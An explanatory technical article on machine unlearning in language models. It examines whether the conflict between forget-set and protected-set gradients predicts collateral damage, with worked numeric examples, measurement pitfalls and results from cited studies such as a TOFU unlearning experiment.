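# Gradient conflict between forget and protected data as a signal of unlearning side effects

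## What unlearning is and why gradients could foretell its damage

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing the influence of chosen training data, or a chosen body of knowledge, from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. One reason to do this is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, memorise parts of their training text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that private details, copyrighted novels and knowledge useful for making biological weapons can resurface as a result. Another reason is that European and Californian privacy laws give people a right to demand deletion of their data.

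Unlearning usually affects more than its target. A model that has unlearned one person's biography may answer questions about other people less accurately, or write worse in general. Developers usually discover this collateral damage by testing the changed model. It would take less work to look for warning signs in the original model, by comparing its response to the data it should forget with its response to the data it should keep. This comparison might explain damage as it happens but fail to predict it beforehand. Even if it did both, removing the conflict between the two kinds of data might not make unlearning safer. Explaining, predicting and reducing damage in this way all rely on the same calculus.

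A neural network computes its output using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Its loss on a set of examples is a number that measures how badly it predicts them. For a language model, this is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text. The negative logarithm is 0.005 for a probability of 0.995 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps against the gradient, each of which lowers the loss a little.

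Unlearning starts from a trained model and two sets of data. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the protected set, which most papers call the retain set, holds what should stay as it was. In principle, unlearning should produce the same model as training from scratch without the forget set, so this retraining reference defines what should be left intact. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a retrained model treats it like any other unseen data from the same source. In that case, a good classifier will still get most of the forget set right after retraining, and a method that drives accuracy on it to zero has gone further than retraining would.

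Retraining is rarely practical, since each deletion request would mean paying for the whole training run again. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, call it infeasible for large language models. Researchers still use it as a standard for comparison in small experiments. The TOFU benchmark, for instance, contains biographies of 200 fictitious authors, so a researcher can train a model on all 200, unlearn a few, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on those few.

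### Three ways to unlearn

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, tries to reverse training on the forget set. Each step moves the weights along the forget gradient to raise the loss there, but that loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple classifier in which an example keeps moving the weights at a constant rate even after the model has forgotten it. On TOFU, they observed what they call catastrophic collapse. When they removed 1% of the authors, the match with the retrained model peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically, and models under prolonged ascent eventually produced gibberish. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) traces such failures to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. If the sets share structure, no procedure can change the loss on one independently of the other.

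An obvious fix is to combine ascent on the forget set with descent on protected data, a method known as gradient difference. Each step adds a weighted forget gradient and subtracts a weighted protected gradient. The July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* still lists this as a common approach. Its weakness is that the two losses are hard to balance, which Bu and colleagues attribute to the forget set usually being far smaller than the protected set. They also note that changing the learning rate alone can substantially change the outcome.

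Negative preference optimization (NPO) modifies gradient ascent by shrinking each example's gradient as the model forgets that example. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method for training models on human preferences, keeping only the dispreferred answers. NPO multiplies each example's ascent gradient by 2πᵝ/(πᵝ + π₀ᵝ), where π is the probability the model now gives to the forget-set answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets how sharply the multiplier falls as π drops. With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the probability is a tenth of its original value. In a logistic-regression setting, they prove that the distance the parameters travel grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Because the multiplier starts at exactly 1, the first step of NPO is the same as the first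 step of gradient ascent. Comparing gradients before unlearning begins therefore gives the same result for both methods, even if they end up with very different models.

How much these methods damage a model's other abilities depends heavily on what they remove. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and checked general ability with MMLU, a broad exam in the same format. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

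| Accuracy after unlearning (%), from Xiao and colleagues | Biosecurity questions (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) | Cybersecurity questions (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 26.6 |
| Ascent with protected descent | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| NPO | 27.1 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 52.9 |
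| NPO with protected descent | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 |

Gradient ascent on the forget data, combined with descent on the protected data, reduced the model's accuracy on both kinds of hazardous knowledge to chance. General ability fell by about 4 points in the cybersecurity case and by about 35 points in the biosecurity case, which left it at chance too. Tuning may explain part of that gap, but a developer would want to know about it before starting.

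### From two gradients to a predicted loss

Write f for the forget gradient and p for the protected gradient, both taken at the same weights. For any small change d in the weights, a Taylor expansion gives the change in the protected loss as approximately p·d + ½ d·Hd. The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. H is the Hessian of the protected loss, a square table that records how fast each entry of p changes as each weight moves, in other words the curvature of the loss. A step of gradient ascent of size h sets d = hf, and substituting it gives

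change in protected loss ≈ h(f·p) + ½h²(f·Hf).

The first term alone is the first-order prediction. If f·p is positive, the step that raises the forget loss also raises the protected loss, which is gradient conflict. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this first-order term in *Confess What You Know*. They call it a single-step diagnostic for the sign and relative order of effects, and do not claim that it describes a whole run. Bu and colleagues keep both terms. When they unlearned TOFU data from Phi-1.5, a small language model, a quadratic curve fitted the losses well in most iterations. The curvature along their update was usually positive, so it added to the protected loss.

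A model with two weights shows how the curvature term overtakes the slope term as the step size h grows. In this example, f = (3, 1), p = (1, 2), and H has 20 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the protected loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The inner product is 3·1 + 1·2 = 5. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives a cosine of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 perpendicular ones. The curvature along f is 20·3² + 2·1² = 182. At h = 0.01, the slope term is 0.05 and the curvature term is 0.009, so the first-order prediction accounts for most of the damage. At h = 0.1, the terms are 0.5 and 0.91, and the prediction misses well over half of the damage. The two terms are equal at a step of about 0.055.

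Curvature can also change which of two forget sets does more damage. Suppose a second candidate forget set has the gradient (1, 3). Its inner product with p is 7 and its cosine is 0.99, so it conflicts more with the protected data than the first set by both measures. At h = 0.01 it also does more damage, 0.072 against 0.059. At h = 0.1 it does less, 0.89 against 1.41, because the first set mainly changes the weight along which the protected loss curves sharply. No measure of gradient similarity captures that curvature.

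The same arithmetic shows the effect of adding descent on protected data. With equal weights on the two parts, the step direction is half of f minus p, or (1, −0.5). Its inner product with p is zero, so the protected loss changes only through curvature. At h = 0.1 it rises by about 0.10, compared with 1.41 for plain ascent, but to first order the forget loss rises only a quarter as fast.

### When the protected gradient vanishes

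In a real model, p may be much smaller than in the example. Training ideally stops where no small step lowers the loss, and the gradient at such a point is zero. In the experiment of Kim and colleagues, the model gave the correct protected answers an average probability of 0.995 before unlearning began. Data fitted that closely produce almost no gradient. Because p is an average, it can also be small when the gradients of individual examples cancel. In that case, unlearning could damage some protected facts even though p for the whole set is close to zero.

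Wu and colleagues make the point exact for a model at the optimum of its full training loss. Let ρ be the share of the training data in the forget set. At the optimum, the weighted gradients of the protected and forget data sum to zero, (1 − ρ)p + ρf = 0, so p = −ρ/(1 − ρ)·f. The protected gradient is a small, reversed copy of the forget gradient, and f·p cannot be positive. To first order, gradient ascent on the forget set should therefore slightly lower the protected loss. If the forget set is a tenth of the data and f is again (3, 1), the inner product is about −1.1. A step of 0.01 does lower the protected loss, by 0.002, but a step of 0.1 raises it by 0.80, so the first-order prediction has the wrong sign for the larger step.

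Their analysis also shows why gradient ascent harms performance on protected data in this situation. To leading order, retraining would shift the weights by ρ/(1 − ρ)·H⁻¹f, which is proportional to the forget gradient with its component in each direction divided by the protected loss's curvature in that direction. In the example, this shift points along (0.15, 0.5), mostly along the weight that barely affects the protected loss, whereas plain ascent moves along (3, 1), mostly along the weight that affects it more. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) derives its update from the same expansion, but the full Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute.

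Most measurements of the vanishing gradient come from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another and forget the earlier ones. The same expansion applies there, although the damage comes from training on a new task rather than from an ascent step. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) dropped the slope term because training had converged, and estimated forgetting from curvature alone. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared first-order (slope) and second-order (curvature) estimates with the forgetting observed. The first-order estimate captured little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted a negative amount, while the second-order estimate followed its rise, especially early on. The paper also found that nearly 10% of the update's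 movement fell on the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature, and that a random step of the same length did negligible harm.

Not every model is at an optimum, however. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small image classifiers on one task and then another, and measured the old task's gradient at the switch. When the old task had been learned to 97–99% accuracy, its gradient was 2–7% of the size of the new task's. When it had been learned to only 78% accuracy, its relative size was 94% in the setting where forgetting was slow and 38% where it was fast. Twenty steps into the new task, under slow forgetting, the slope term made up 25–35% of the estimated change for the well-learned tasks and 57% for the task learned to 78%. Under fast forgetting, the figures were 10–12% and 23%. The slope term is therefore small but not absent in well-fitted models,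 and it matters most where the protected data are poorly learned. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) describes how a developer can use training losses and gradient sizes to check which case applies before relying on curvature.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *How Hard Can It Be?*, that curvature is negligible in practice. They bound the ratio of the curvature term to the slope term by half the learning rate times the largest curvature. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and curvatures below 200, that is under 1%. But they derive this bound for the effect of a descent step on the same example used to compute it. In that case, the slope term is the squared length of the gradient and shrinks no faster than the curvature term. For a forget step and a protected loss, the ratio is ½h(f·Hf)/|f·p|, which has no upper limit as p shrinks. At their learning rate, the ratio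 in the two-weight example is 0.2%, but it rises to 180% if p is a thousand times smaller.

Their other defence, that they recompute the gradients at every step, is stronger. A protected gradient that begins at zero does not stay there, because moving the weights by d changes it by about Hd. Suppose p starts at zero and f stays at (3, 1) for ten steps of 0.01. The protected loss rises by 0.91 in total. The first-order prediction from the original weights is zero, but ten first-order predictions, each made from the current weights, add up to 0.82, or 90% of the damage. The recomputed predictions include most of the effect of curvature because curvature changes the gradient between steps. Gradient products can therefore closely match the damage during a run even if the product computed beforehand is uninformative.

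### Two sign conventions for one fact

Papers on gradient conflict appear to disagree about which sign indicates harm. Kim and colleagues and Chen and colleagues differentiate the ordinary loss on both the forget and protected data, and they treat a positive product of the two gradients as a sign of harm. Xiao and colleagues and *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) diagnose conflict when the product is negative. In the latter, a negative product along a component of the gradients means that improving one objective worsens the other.

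The difference comes from which function they differentiate. Optimisation software minimises, so to raise the forget loss, a programmer has it minimise the negative of that loss. The gradient of this unlearning objective is g = −f. In the two-weight example, g = (−3, −1), its dot product with p is −5, and the cosine between them is −0.71. The software steps against g, and therefore along f, so a negative g·p describes the same step as a positive f·p, and the protected loss rises by the same 0.05 to first order.

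The vocabulary can also mislead. Chen and colleagues call gradients "aligned" when their product is positive, which sounds good but means that unlearning conflicts with preserving the protected data. Their extreme case, in which the forget set and the protected set are identical, can be used to check any paper's sign convention, because the conflict must then be at its worst. The cosine in this case is 1 with ordinary losses and −1 with the unlearning objective. From here on, f and p follow the ordinary-loss convention.

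For NPO, the translation is exact only at the first step. Later the method weights the forget examples unequally, so the gradient of its objective is no longer −f, and the two products can indicate different effects at the same point in a run. In every case, the inner product of p with the actual weight change determines the first-order effect.

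## How the conflict is measured in a model

A language model has billions of weights, and the protected set is too large to process in full. Measuring the gradient conflict therefore requires choosing which examples to use, how to compare their gradients and how to account for noise. These choices can change the result for the same model.

### From probes to gradients

A developer first chooses protected probes, which are examples of what the model should still be able to do after unlearning. The result applies only to the abilities the probes test. If every probe is a history question, the measurement won't show whether unlearning could harm the model's knowledge of chemistry.

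The format of the probes matters as well as their topic. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, a choice of four letters, and structured data, and compared the gradients in eight language models. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same kind of answer had a cosine of about 0.4 after correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark with different kinds of answer had a cosine of about zero. These gradients came from ordinary fine-tuning, but the finding suggests that in unlearning, a multiple-choice forget set may conflict with harmless multiple-choice probes, because unlearning would weaken the model's ability to answer in that format, and show no conflict with closely related facts written as prose. Using probes in several formats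 helps separate the effects of format and topic.

Next, the developer runs both sets through the model at the same weights, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to get the gradients. For question-and-answer data, the loss usually covers only the answer. Averaging the gradients over each set gives f and p. Kim, Jung and colleagues used 64 examples per dataset and left out the tables that convert words into numbers and back, so that shared vocabulary could not make the gradients look similar. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) shows that in the input table, the gradients for two tokens (words or pieces of words) have a dot product of zero unless the tokens are the same.

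The developer then compares f with p and repeats the comparison on fresh batches to see how much the result varies. A baseline for "no conflict" also helps. Kim, Jung and colleagues measured the cosines for 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither a task nor a kind of answer. The cosines averaged −0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so the researchers treated anything within 0.02 of zero as no alignment. Another model or sample size would need its own baseline.

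To follow the conflict during unlearning, the developer recomputes both gradients as the weights change. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (Patel and Qiu, 2025) plots the cosine throughout unlearning for image classifiers. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tracks inner products while the language model Llama-2-7B unlearns 5% of the TOFU authors in about 60 steps. This paper differentiates the unlearning objective, so a negative product indicates harm. Under gradient ascent, the products for the forget data and for the other data both began near zero, reached large negative values between steps 20 and 40, and then shrank again. Damage accumulates over the whole run, so the small values at the end did not mean that the model had recovered. The values at the start gave little indication of how large the later ones would be.

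### Size, angle and sign

To first order, a step of plain gradient ascent changes the protected loss by the step size times the inner product f·p. Dividing f·p by the squared length of f gives the rise in protected loss per unit rise in forget loss. For f = (3, 1) and p = (1, 2), this ratio is 5/10, so the protected loss rises half as fast as the forget loss. The ratio is useful for comparing forget sets because developers usually continue until the model has forgotten enough, however many steps that takes.

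The product is also symmetric. Chen and colleagues point out that it therefore determines how a descent step on the protected data changes the forget loss. When f·p is positive, a step that repairs protected knowledge also brings back some of what the model should forget.

Cosine similarity measures only the angle between the two gradients, not their sizes. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), for example, uses it to reduce the effect of gradient size when tracing which training texts influenced a model. But the predicted damage depends on gradient size. If p becomes a thousand times smaller, the predicted damage does too, while the cosine stays the same, so a cosine of 0.7 can occur with serious damage or almost none.

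Sign agreement is the share of weights for which f and p have the same sign. For each of these weights, ascent moves the weight in a direction that raises the protected loss. The measure ignores the size of the entries. With f = (3, 1, 1) and p = (2, −1, −1), the signs agree for only one weight in three, but the inner product is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the step still raises the protected loss. Signs are more useful for studying individual weights. When a method combines ascent on the forget set with descent on protected data, entries with the same sign partly cancel. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* proves that, where they nearly cancel, a small enough change to the weight improves one objective at the expense of the other. The paper applies similar reasoning to singular directions, the perpendicular components that make up a layer's combined gradient.

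A developer can compute all three measures for the whole model or for each layer. Inner products add up across layers, but cosines do not. If one layer has a product of 5 and another has −5, the total is zero, and training both layers at the same rate causes no first-order damage. Training only the first layer leaves a conflict of 5. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the products were much larger in the first 11 layers than in the middle and late layers, except for the output layer, where they were also large. But early layers may be the hardest to measure. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) models how noise builds up as gradients are computed backwards from the output, and treats the output layer as the most reliable point of comparison.

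### Comparing activations instead

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces while the model processes a token. Comparing activations takes less compute than comparing gradients because it only requires running the model forwards. A simple measure is the cosine or the distance between the mean activation on the forget set and the mean activation on the protected set. The cosine can be high even when the means are far apart. For example, the means (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a cosine of 1, but the distance between them is 12.7.

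Cosine can also be high for reasons unrelated to the two sets. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If the layer adds (10, 10) to the activations for every text, the vectors become (11, 10) and (10, 11), with a cosine of 0.995. Subtracting the average activation on general text before comparing the sets removes this shared component.

Means also leave out how activations vary within a set. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. A developer can take the top k directions from each set, square the cosine of the angle between each direction in one set and each direction in the other, add up the squares and divide by k. The result is 1 if the two groups of directions span the same space and 0 if every direction in one group is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

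*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the cosine between top principal directions to compare the same text before and after unlearning, so it measures a change that has already happened. The paper also uses centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two models arrange the same examples. This method needs matching examples, so it cannot directly compare a forget set with a different protected set.

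### Why similar activations need not conflict

For a single layer and a single token, simple algebra connects activations with gradients. A linear layer multiplies its input activation a by a weight matrix W to produce Wa. Let e be the error signal, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in that output. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss through output i and input j, so its gradient entry is eᵢaⱼ. The inner product of the forget and protected gradients is the sum of all the products of matching entries, which separates into two factors:

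gradient product = (a_f·a_p) × (e_f·e_p).

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses this identity to compute gradient dot products without constructing the gradients themselves. The identity also means that, for one layer and one token, the gradient cosine equals the activation cosine multiplied by the error-signal cosine.

Suppose that the two activations have a cosine of 0.9 and that all the vectors have length 1. The effect of a gradient-ascent step of 0.01 then depends on the error signals:

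| Error signals | Gradient product | First-order change in protected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.9 | rises by 0.009 |
| Perpendicular | 0 | none |
| Opposite | −0.9 | falls by 0.009 |

The same activation overlap can therefore accompany damage, no effect or a benefit, depending on the error signals. But if the activations are perpendicular, this layer contributes no conflict, whatever the error signals are.

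*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses a case in which two different answers follow the same prompt, the activations are identical, and the model spreads its probability evenly over M possible tokens. The output-layer gradients for the two answers have a negative inner product, because making one answer more likely makes the other less likely. Their cosine is −1/(M − 1). With two possible tokens this is −1, but with a hundred it is about −0.01, so the gradients can be nearly orthogonal even when the activations are identical.

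Real text has many tokens, so the gradient product becomes a sum over every pair of one forget token and one protected token. Comparing mean activations can miss most of this sum. For example, if a forget text has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and error signals e and −e, their gradients are identical and add together. The text can therefore conflict strongly with a protected example, even though its mean activation is zero, which suggests no overlap with anything.

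### What the measurement costs

One gradient of a 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Comparing two average gradients is manageable, but storing separate gradients for 64 examples would take about 900 gigabytes. Kim, Jung and colleagues avoided this by compressing each gradient to 16,384 numbers with a random projection that preserves inner products on average.

The activation-times-error formula also reduces computation, because a single backward pass over a batch provides the activations and error signals needed to compute the gradient product of every pair of examples. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, used a version of this method to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model. They processed about 88 examples per second, compared with 26 for a direct implementation, and kept about 95% of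 normal training speed with no increase in peak memory. A shortcut in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) needs even less computation. It keeps only a term from the output layer, the product of the hidden states times the product of the prediction errors, so it leaves out any conflict in earlier layers.

The compute required still limits what researchers measure. Wang and colleagues restricted their detailed analysis to one model and one forget set because calculating the products in full took a lot of compute. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* uses the size of the combined gradient in each singular direction as a substitute for the conflict, because measuring the conflict itself would require computing the forget and protected gradients separately.

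### What distorts the reading

Sampling noise makes gradients look less similar than they are. Suppose that each example's gradient consists of a component shared by its whole set plus independent noise. The set's coherence c is the share of the squared length that comes from the shared component, and the average cosine between different examples in the set estimates it. Kim, Jung and colleagues show that the expected cosine between examples from two sets is

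measured cosine = true cosine × √(c_f × c_p).

If noise makes up half the squared length of the gradient for each set, each coherence is 0.5 and the measured cosine is half the true one. A true conflict of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. Dividing the measured cosine by the square root of the product of the two coherences corrects for this, but the correction is unstable when either coherence is close to zero.

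Averaging gradients before comparing them also reduces the noise. The average of 64 gradients has a coherence of 0.88 if single examples have a coherence of 0.1, but only 0.39 if they have a coherence of 0.01. Noise is less of a problem for the inner product, because independent noise makes it more variable without pulling it towards zero.

An average can also hide a group of facts that unlearning would damage badly. If 95 of 100 protected facts have a dot product of −0.1 with the forget gradient and the other five have a dot product of 1.9, the average is zero. The measurement then predicts no damage to the set, even though five facts face a substantial loss. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, avoid this problem by examining the full distribution of cosines. They studied a method that trains a model on invented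 facts to replace real ones. Fewer than 10% of pairs of real passages had gradients with a negative cosine, compared with nearly half of pairs of invented passages. A negative cosine was the harmful sign because the model had to learn all these passages together. For a forget set and a protected set, a positive cosine is the harmful sign, and the same kind of distribution would show how many protected examples have strongly positive values.

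The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can reverse the sign of the prediction. Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, this gives nearly every weight a change of the same size, so only the signs of the entries in the forget gradient f matter. If f = (3, 1) and the protected gradient p = (1, −2), their dot product is 3 − 2 = 1, which predicts damage. But Adam moves the weights along (1, 1), whose dot product with p is 1 − 2 = −1, so the protected loss falls.

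Replacing f with the step that the optimizer actually takes corrects this problem. Ding and colleagues tested this correction in ordinary training, not unlearning. Estimates based on raw gradients had a correlation of about 0.74 with the true changes in performance, while estimates based on Adam's step had a correlation above 0.99. In another test, the raw-gradient estimates had a correlation of only about 0.11 with each example's true contribution under Adam. The size of the error depends on the test, but a developer who plans to unlearn with Adam has little reason to use the raw gradient.

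Training only part of the model also changes the measured conflict. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix fixed and adds an adapter, the product of two small trainable matrices, B and A. B usually starts at zero, so the first step changes only B. For one token, the conflict is then the error-signal product times (Aa_f)·(Aa_p), which compares the activations after A has compressed them. If A is random and compresses them to 32 numbers, perpendicular activations typically end up with a cosine of around 0.18, positive or negative. Conflict in the full model is therefore an unreliable guide to conflict in the adapter, so Ye and colleagues computed their gradients for the adapter weights.

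### Measuring the damage itself

Testing whether gradient conflict predicts side effects requires a good measure of damage. Comparing final scores can be misleading because methods that forget more usually also damage more. Ye and colleagues therefore use Retain Cost, the drop in accuracy on protected questions divided by the drop on forget questions. When they made Llama-3-8B forget facts about public figures with gradient ascent, accuracy fell 12.8 points on protected questions and 45.5 on forget questions, a Retain Cost of 0.28. When they trained it on invented replacement facts instead, accuracy fell 38.9 and 29.9 points, a Retain Cost of 1.30. The ratio resembles the exchange rate between the two losses, but it describes a whole run. It compares methods fairly only if damage grows roughly in proportion to forgetting.

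A drop in accuracy may also be easy to reverse. Xu and colleagues gave Yi-6B, another language model, 100 unlearning requests in a row. With gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.000005, accuracy on protected data fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, but brief fine-tuning restored it to 65.0%. At a rate of 0.00003, accuracy fell to zero, and the same fine-tuning restored it to only 1.8%. Accuracy after unlearning was very low in both cases, but only the higher rate caused lasting damage.

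The most serious difficulty is damage that nobody tests for. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for valid questions that the original model answered well, the unlearned model answered badly, and the forget set did not contain the information to answer. They examined four methods:

- LLMU combines gradient ascent with descent on protected data and also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to forget prompts.
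- GAKL combines ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on protected data.
- NPOGD combines NPO with descent on protected data.
- RMU disrupts the model's activations on forget data while keeping those on protected data stable.

RMU's forget set consisted of biology texts from WMDP, and the other methods used 50 harmful examples on subjects such as drugs and weapons.

A language model wrote the "adjacent" questions, which are harmless questions based on keywords from the forget data. After filtering, 105 remained for RMU and 161 for the other methods. The "latent" questions cover broader topics. To find them, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train another model to write valid questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They kept the questions that earned the maximum reward and removed near-duplicates, which left 75 to 350 per method. A language model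 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table compares the results with scores on MT-Bench, a standard set of open-ended questions graded in the same way, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Scores before and after unlearning, from Ko and colleagues | Adjacent questions | Adjacent answers graded 1 after unlearning | Latent questions | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 5.9 → 1.1 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
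| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.1 → 1.1 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 6.2 → 1.2 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.7 → 1.0 | 7.3 → 7.0 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The RMU model's answers to 98.7% of the latent questions received the lowest grade, 1. The search selected questions that the model failed, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The adjacent questions are better evidence of how often damage occurs near the forget set, because they were chosen without looking at the unlearned model's answers. Between 32% and 75% of answers to those questions received the lowest grade, while MMLU scores barely changed.

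The test format may explain part of this gap. On MMLU the model chooses an answer, whereas on the adjacent questions it has to write one. Scores on MT-Bench, which also requires writing, fell by as much as 1.6 points. If a developer used MMLU questions as protected probes, the gradients could correctly predict little change on MMLU without revealing that the model would stop writing coherent answers about virology.

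Ko and colleagues added the newly found questions to LLMU's protected set over three rounds, unlearning again and searching for new failures each time, but this did not solve the problem. The average score on adjacent questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7, and each new search still found latent questions on which the model averaged between 1.06 and 1.14. Because the failures changed with each run, a list of probes written beforehand is unlikely to include them all. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to models that process images as well as text. Its probes come from patterns that the researchers extracted by hand, mostly from text, so damage to visual recognition remains largely untested.

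## An unlearning run in which gradient products matched the damage

People who ask a company to remove their personal details from a language model cannot see which details it has learned, so they may leave out facts it knows and list others it never learned. Kim and colleagues reproduced both mistakes in a controlled experiment and tracked the gradient products throughout each unlearning run. The products indicated that the never-learned facts were the main source of damage, and adding them to the request did make the damage worse.

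### Three kinds of facts about twenty authors

The experiment used the *TOFU* benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Kim and colleagues chose 20 authors as targets and divided 15 of each author's pairs into three groups of five. They left out the remaining five pairs.

| Group | Did the model learn it? | Did the request include it? | Pairs in total |
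|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised and requested | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| Memorised but omitted | Yes | No | 100 |
| Requested but never learned | No | Yes | 100 |

They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the two memorised groups and on a protected set of 3,600 pairs, 20 for each of the other 180 authors. They then unlearned by gradient ascent on all the model's weights, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and 16 pairs per step. The forget set contained only the memorised requested facts in the first run, and the second run added the never-learned facts.

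The second forget set is half memorised and half never learned, so its gradient is the average of two gradients. Call them m for the memorised requested facts and n for the never-learned ones. For an ascent step of size h, the first-order prediction splits in the same way:

change in protected loss ≈ ½h(m·p) + ½h(n·p).

Kim and colleagues recomputed both products at every step of the second run, and n·p was always much larger than m·p. By this account, most of the harm to the protected facts came from trying to remove facts the model did not have.

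### What happened to the protected answers

The average probabilities that the model gave to the correct answers fit that account. They began at 0.995 for both groups in the table.

| Step | Requested facts, first run | Protected facts, first run | Requested facts, second run | Protected facts, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.888 | 0.623 | 0.744 |
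| 36 | 0.442 | 0.749 | 0.410 | 0.485 |
| 48 | 0.327 | 0.669 | 0.350 | 0.435 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.658 | 0.292 | 0.412 |

"Requested facts" here means only the memorised ones. By step 60, both runs had reduced the probability of these facts to about 0.3, but the protected probability was 0.658 in the first run and 0.412 in the second. At every step from 24 onwards, the two runs had forgotten similar amounts and the second had done more damage, so the gap does not depend on stopping at step 60. The ratio of the fall in protected probability to the fall in requested probability was 0.49 in the first run and 0.83 in the second.

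A rough calculation supports the ordering of the two products. Based on the final probabilities, the loss on protected data rose by about 0.41 per token in the first run and 0.88 in the second. If the memorised facts did damage at the same rate in both runs, they would account for about 0.21 of the second figure, since they made up half the forget set. The never-learned facts would then account for the other 0.67, about three times as much. That assumption is untested, and the memorised facts were clearly not harmless, since unlearning them alone lowered the protected probability by more than half as much as the mixed request did.

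The difference between the runs almost disappears under ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer reappears, in the same order, in the model's answer. On the protected facts, ROUGE-L fell from 0.991 to 0.640 in the first run and to 0.609 in the second, though the gap had been wider at step 24 (0.807 against 0.701). One likely reason the two measures disagree is that a model can assign a much lower probability to an answer and still write the same words. On questions about real authors, which were in neither set, the second run cut the answer probability from 0.058 to 0.004, while ROUGE-L ended at 0.750, close to the first run's 0.776. Someone who reads only the model's answers would therefore see much less damage from the never-learned facts than the probabilities suggest.

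### Facts about the same author

Kim and colleagues also wanted to know whether forgetting some facts about an author spreads to the omitted ones. A fall in the probability of the omitted facts isn't enough to show this, because unlearning may have damaged everything equally. They therefore subtract the rise in protected loss from the rise in loss on each of the other two groups. With o as the gradient on the omitted facts, the two measures for a step of the first run are:

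- **Targeted forgetting** is the rise on the requested facts minus the rise on the protected facts, approximately h(m·m − m·p).
- **Generalisation to the same entity** is the rise on the omitted facts minus the rise on the protected facts, approximately h(m·o − m·p).

Targeted forgetting rose sharply during the first run, while generalisation stayed near zero. The final probabilities were 0.312 for the requested facts, 0.624 for the omitted facts and 0.658 for the protected facts. The omitted facts were about the authors the model was unlearning, but they were damaged hardly more than the protected facts, which were about 180 other people. Sharing a subject with the requested facts was a poor predictor of damage in this run, and the gradients reflected that.

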